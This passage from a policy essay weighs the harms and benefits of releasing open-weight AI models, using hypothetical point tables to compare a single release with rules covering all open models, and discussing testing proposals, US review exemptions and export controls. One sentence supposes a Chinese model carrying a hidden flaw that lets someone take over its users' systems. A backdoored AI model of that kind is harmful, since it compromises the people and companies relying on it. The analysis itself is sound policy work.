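| Models available | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
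| Closed models only | 30 | 60 |
| Closed models and existing open-weight models | 44 | 92 |
| All of these and one new open-weight model | 50 | 100 |

An assessor judges the new release by comparing the last two rows. The release adds 6 points of harm and 8 of benefit, for a small net benefit of 2 points.

The signatories' case for this release is much weaker than their case for open weights in general. Start-ups could already build on free models, and companies could already keep their data to themselves, so the release can be credited only with what it does better. Crediting it with everything that open-weight models provide beyond closed ones (40 points), but counting against it only the harm it adds beyond that of existing open-weight models (6 points), gives a net good of 34. With GLM-5.2, that would mean crediting one release with all 66 hours while counting against it only the attacks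 that no other open-weight model could have assisted.

The signatories argue that outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. Nobody would have needed those safeguards if the developer had kept the model private and unused. So for a single release, public scrutiny reduces the harm, but it counts as a separate benefit only when people learn something that makes other models safer.

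Amodei's case against a release is also weaker when the baseline includes existing open-weight models. Attackers who want a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw already have GLM-5.2, so another model of the same quality gives them little. Counting all the harm that open-weight models add to the harm from closed ones (20 points), but only the new model's own 8 points of benefit, would give a false net harm of 12 points.

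His argument is strongest for the first open-weight model to cross a dangerous threshold. Suppose that, in biology, closed models would allow 10 points of harm and 80 of benefit, existing open-weight models would raise these to 14 and 85, and a new one would raise them to 60 and 90. Releasing the new model would add 46 points of harm and only 5 of benefit. A second model with the same abilities would add almost nothing to either. Because developers cannot withdraw the first model after release, a test is useful only if it comes before.

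A matched trial like the one suggested for biology could measure how much a new model helps defenders and attackers. Investigators would analyse a log like Hugging Face's, and testers imitating attackers would attempt an intrusion. Half of each group would use the new model, and the other half would use the best existing open-weight model.

### A rule for all open-weight models

The effect of a rule that somehow removed every open-weight model is the difference between the first and last rows of the table. The rule would prevent 20 points of harm and remove 40 points of benefit, for a net loss of 20 points. Nvidia's observation that risks are not unique to open systems is true of 30 of the 50 points of harm, or 60%. The same share of the benefit, 60 of 100 points, is also not unique to open systems. Someone who treated all of the harm as common to every model, but still counted 40 points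 of benefit as unique to open ones, would put the net loss at 40 points, twice the correct figure.

With the biology numbers, the same rule would prevent 50 points of harm and remove 10 points of benefit, a net good of 40. A matched baseline therefore does not favour openness or restriction in general. In both fields, open weights as a class have larger benefits and larger harms than a single release. The signatories are right to cite the benefits of the whole class when they oppose a rule that would cover it, provided they also count the harms of that class.

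No government could impose exactly this rule, because people would keep the weights they had already downloaded. Each proposal under discussion in July would have left attackers and honest users with a different set of models.

| Rule | What attackers could still use | What honest users could still use |
|---|---|---|
| US companies may not use Chinese open-weight models | All of them | American and other foreign models |
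| US developers may not publish weights | Foreign models and old American ones | The same |
| No country allows new open-weight models | Old ones, which gradually fall behind | The same, and closed models with vetting |
| All countries test capable models before release | Those that pass, and old ones | The same, and closed models with vetting |

Amodei and the signatories rightly agree about the rule in the first row. Anthropic had seen reports that officials were considering it. Amodei pointed out that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The rule would prevent almost no misuse but would deprive honest companies of useful models, so the substitution share is higher for harms than for benefits. The exception is a model with a hidden flaw that lets someone take over its users' systems. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain such flaws, and a ban would protect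 the companies that obeyed it from them.

The signatories' warning about innovation moving overseas is most relevant to the second row, where both attackers and honest users could turn to foreign models.

Only a worldwide rule would keep most new open-weight models from both groups. If closed developers had already vetted organisations like Hugging Face and would let them analyse real attack code, honest users would lose much less than the table of harms and benefits suggests, and attackers would still face safeguards. If vetting began only after an attack, as it did for Hugging Face, many defenders would lose tools when they needed them.

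Amodei's testing proposal falls between judging one release and restricting them all, because it would cover every sufficiently capable model but pass or fail each on its own results. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. A developer whose closed model fails could add safeguards and try again, but others can remove most safeguards from open-weight models, so the tests might block more of those. Blocking them would be justified if they added more harm than benefit to what people already had, so the tests would need to measure both.

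In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models would be exempt from the US administration's new voluntary safety reviews of frontier models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption after officials met large technology companies. Exempting weaker models makes sense because they add little to the harm people can already do. But an open-weight model as capable as the reviewed closed ones may add more harm than they do, and nobody can withdraw it if a problem appears later. Amodei, by contrast, preferred to exempt less capable models, whether or not their weights were open.

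Chinese developers did not face a general ban either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of them on its trade blacklist over distillation, although some restrictions on government purchases applied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Wherever officials apply them, these controls raise the same question as Amodei's chip controls, because a measure that keeps a future model like GLM-5.2 from attackers may also keep it from breached companies like Hugging Face.
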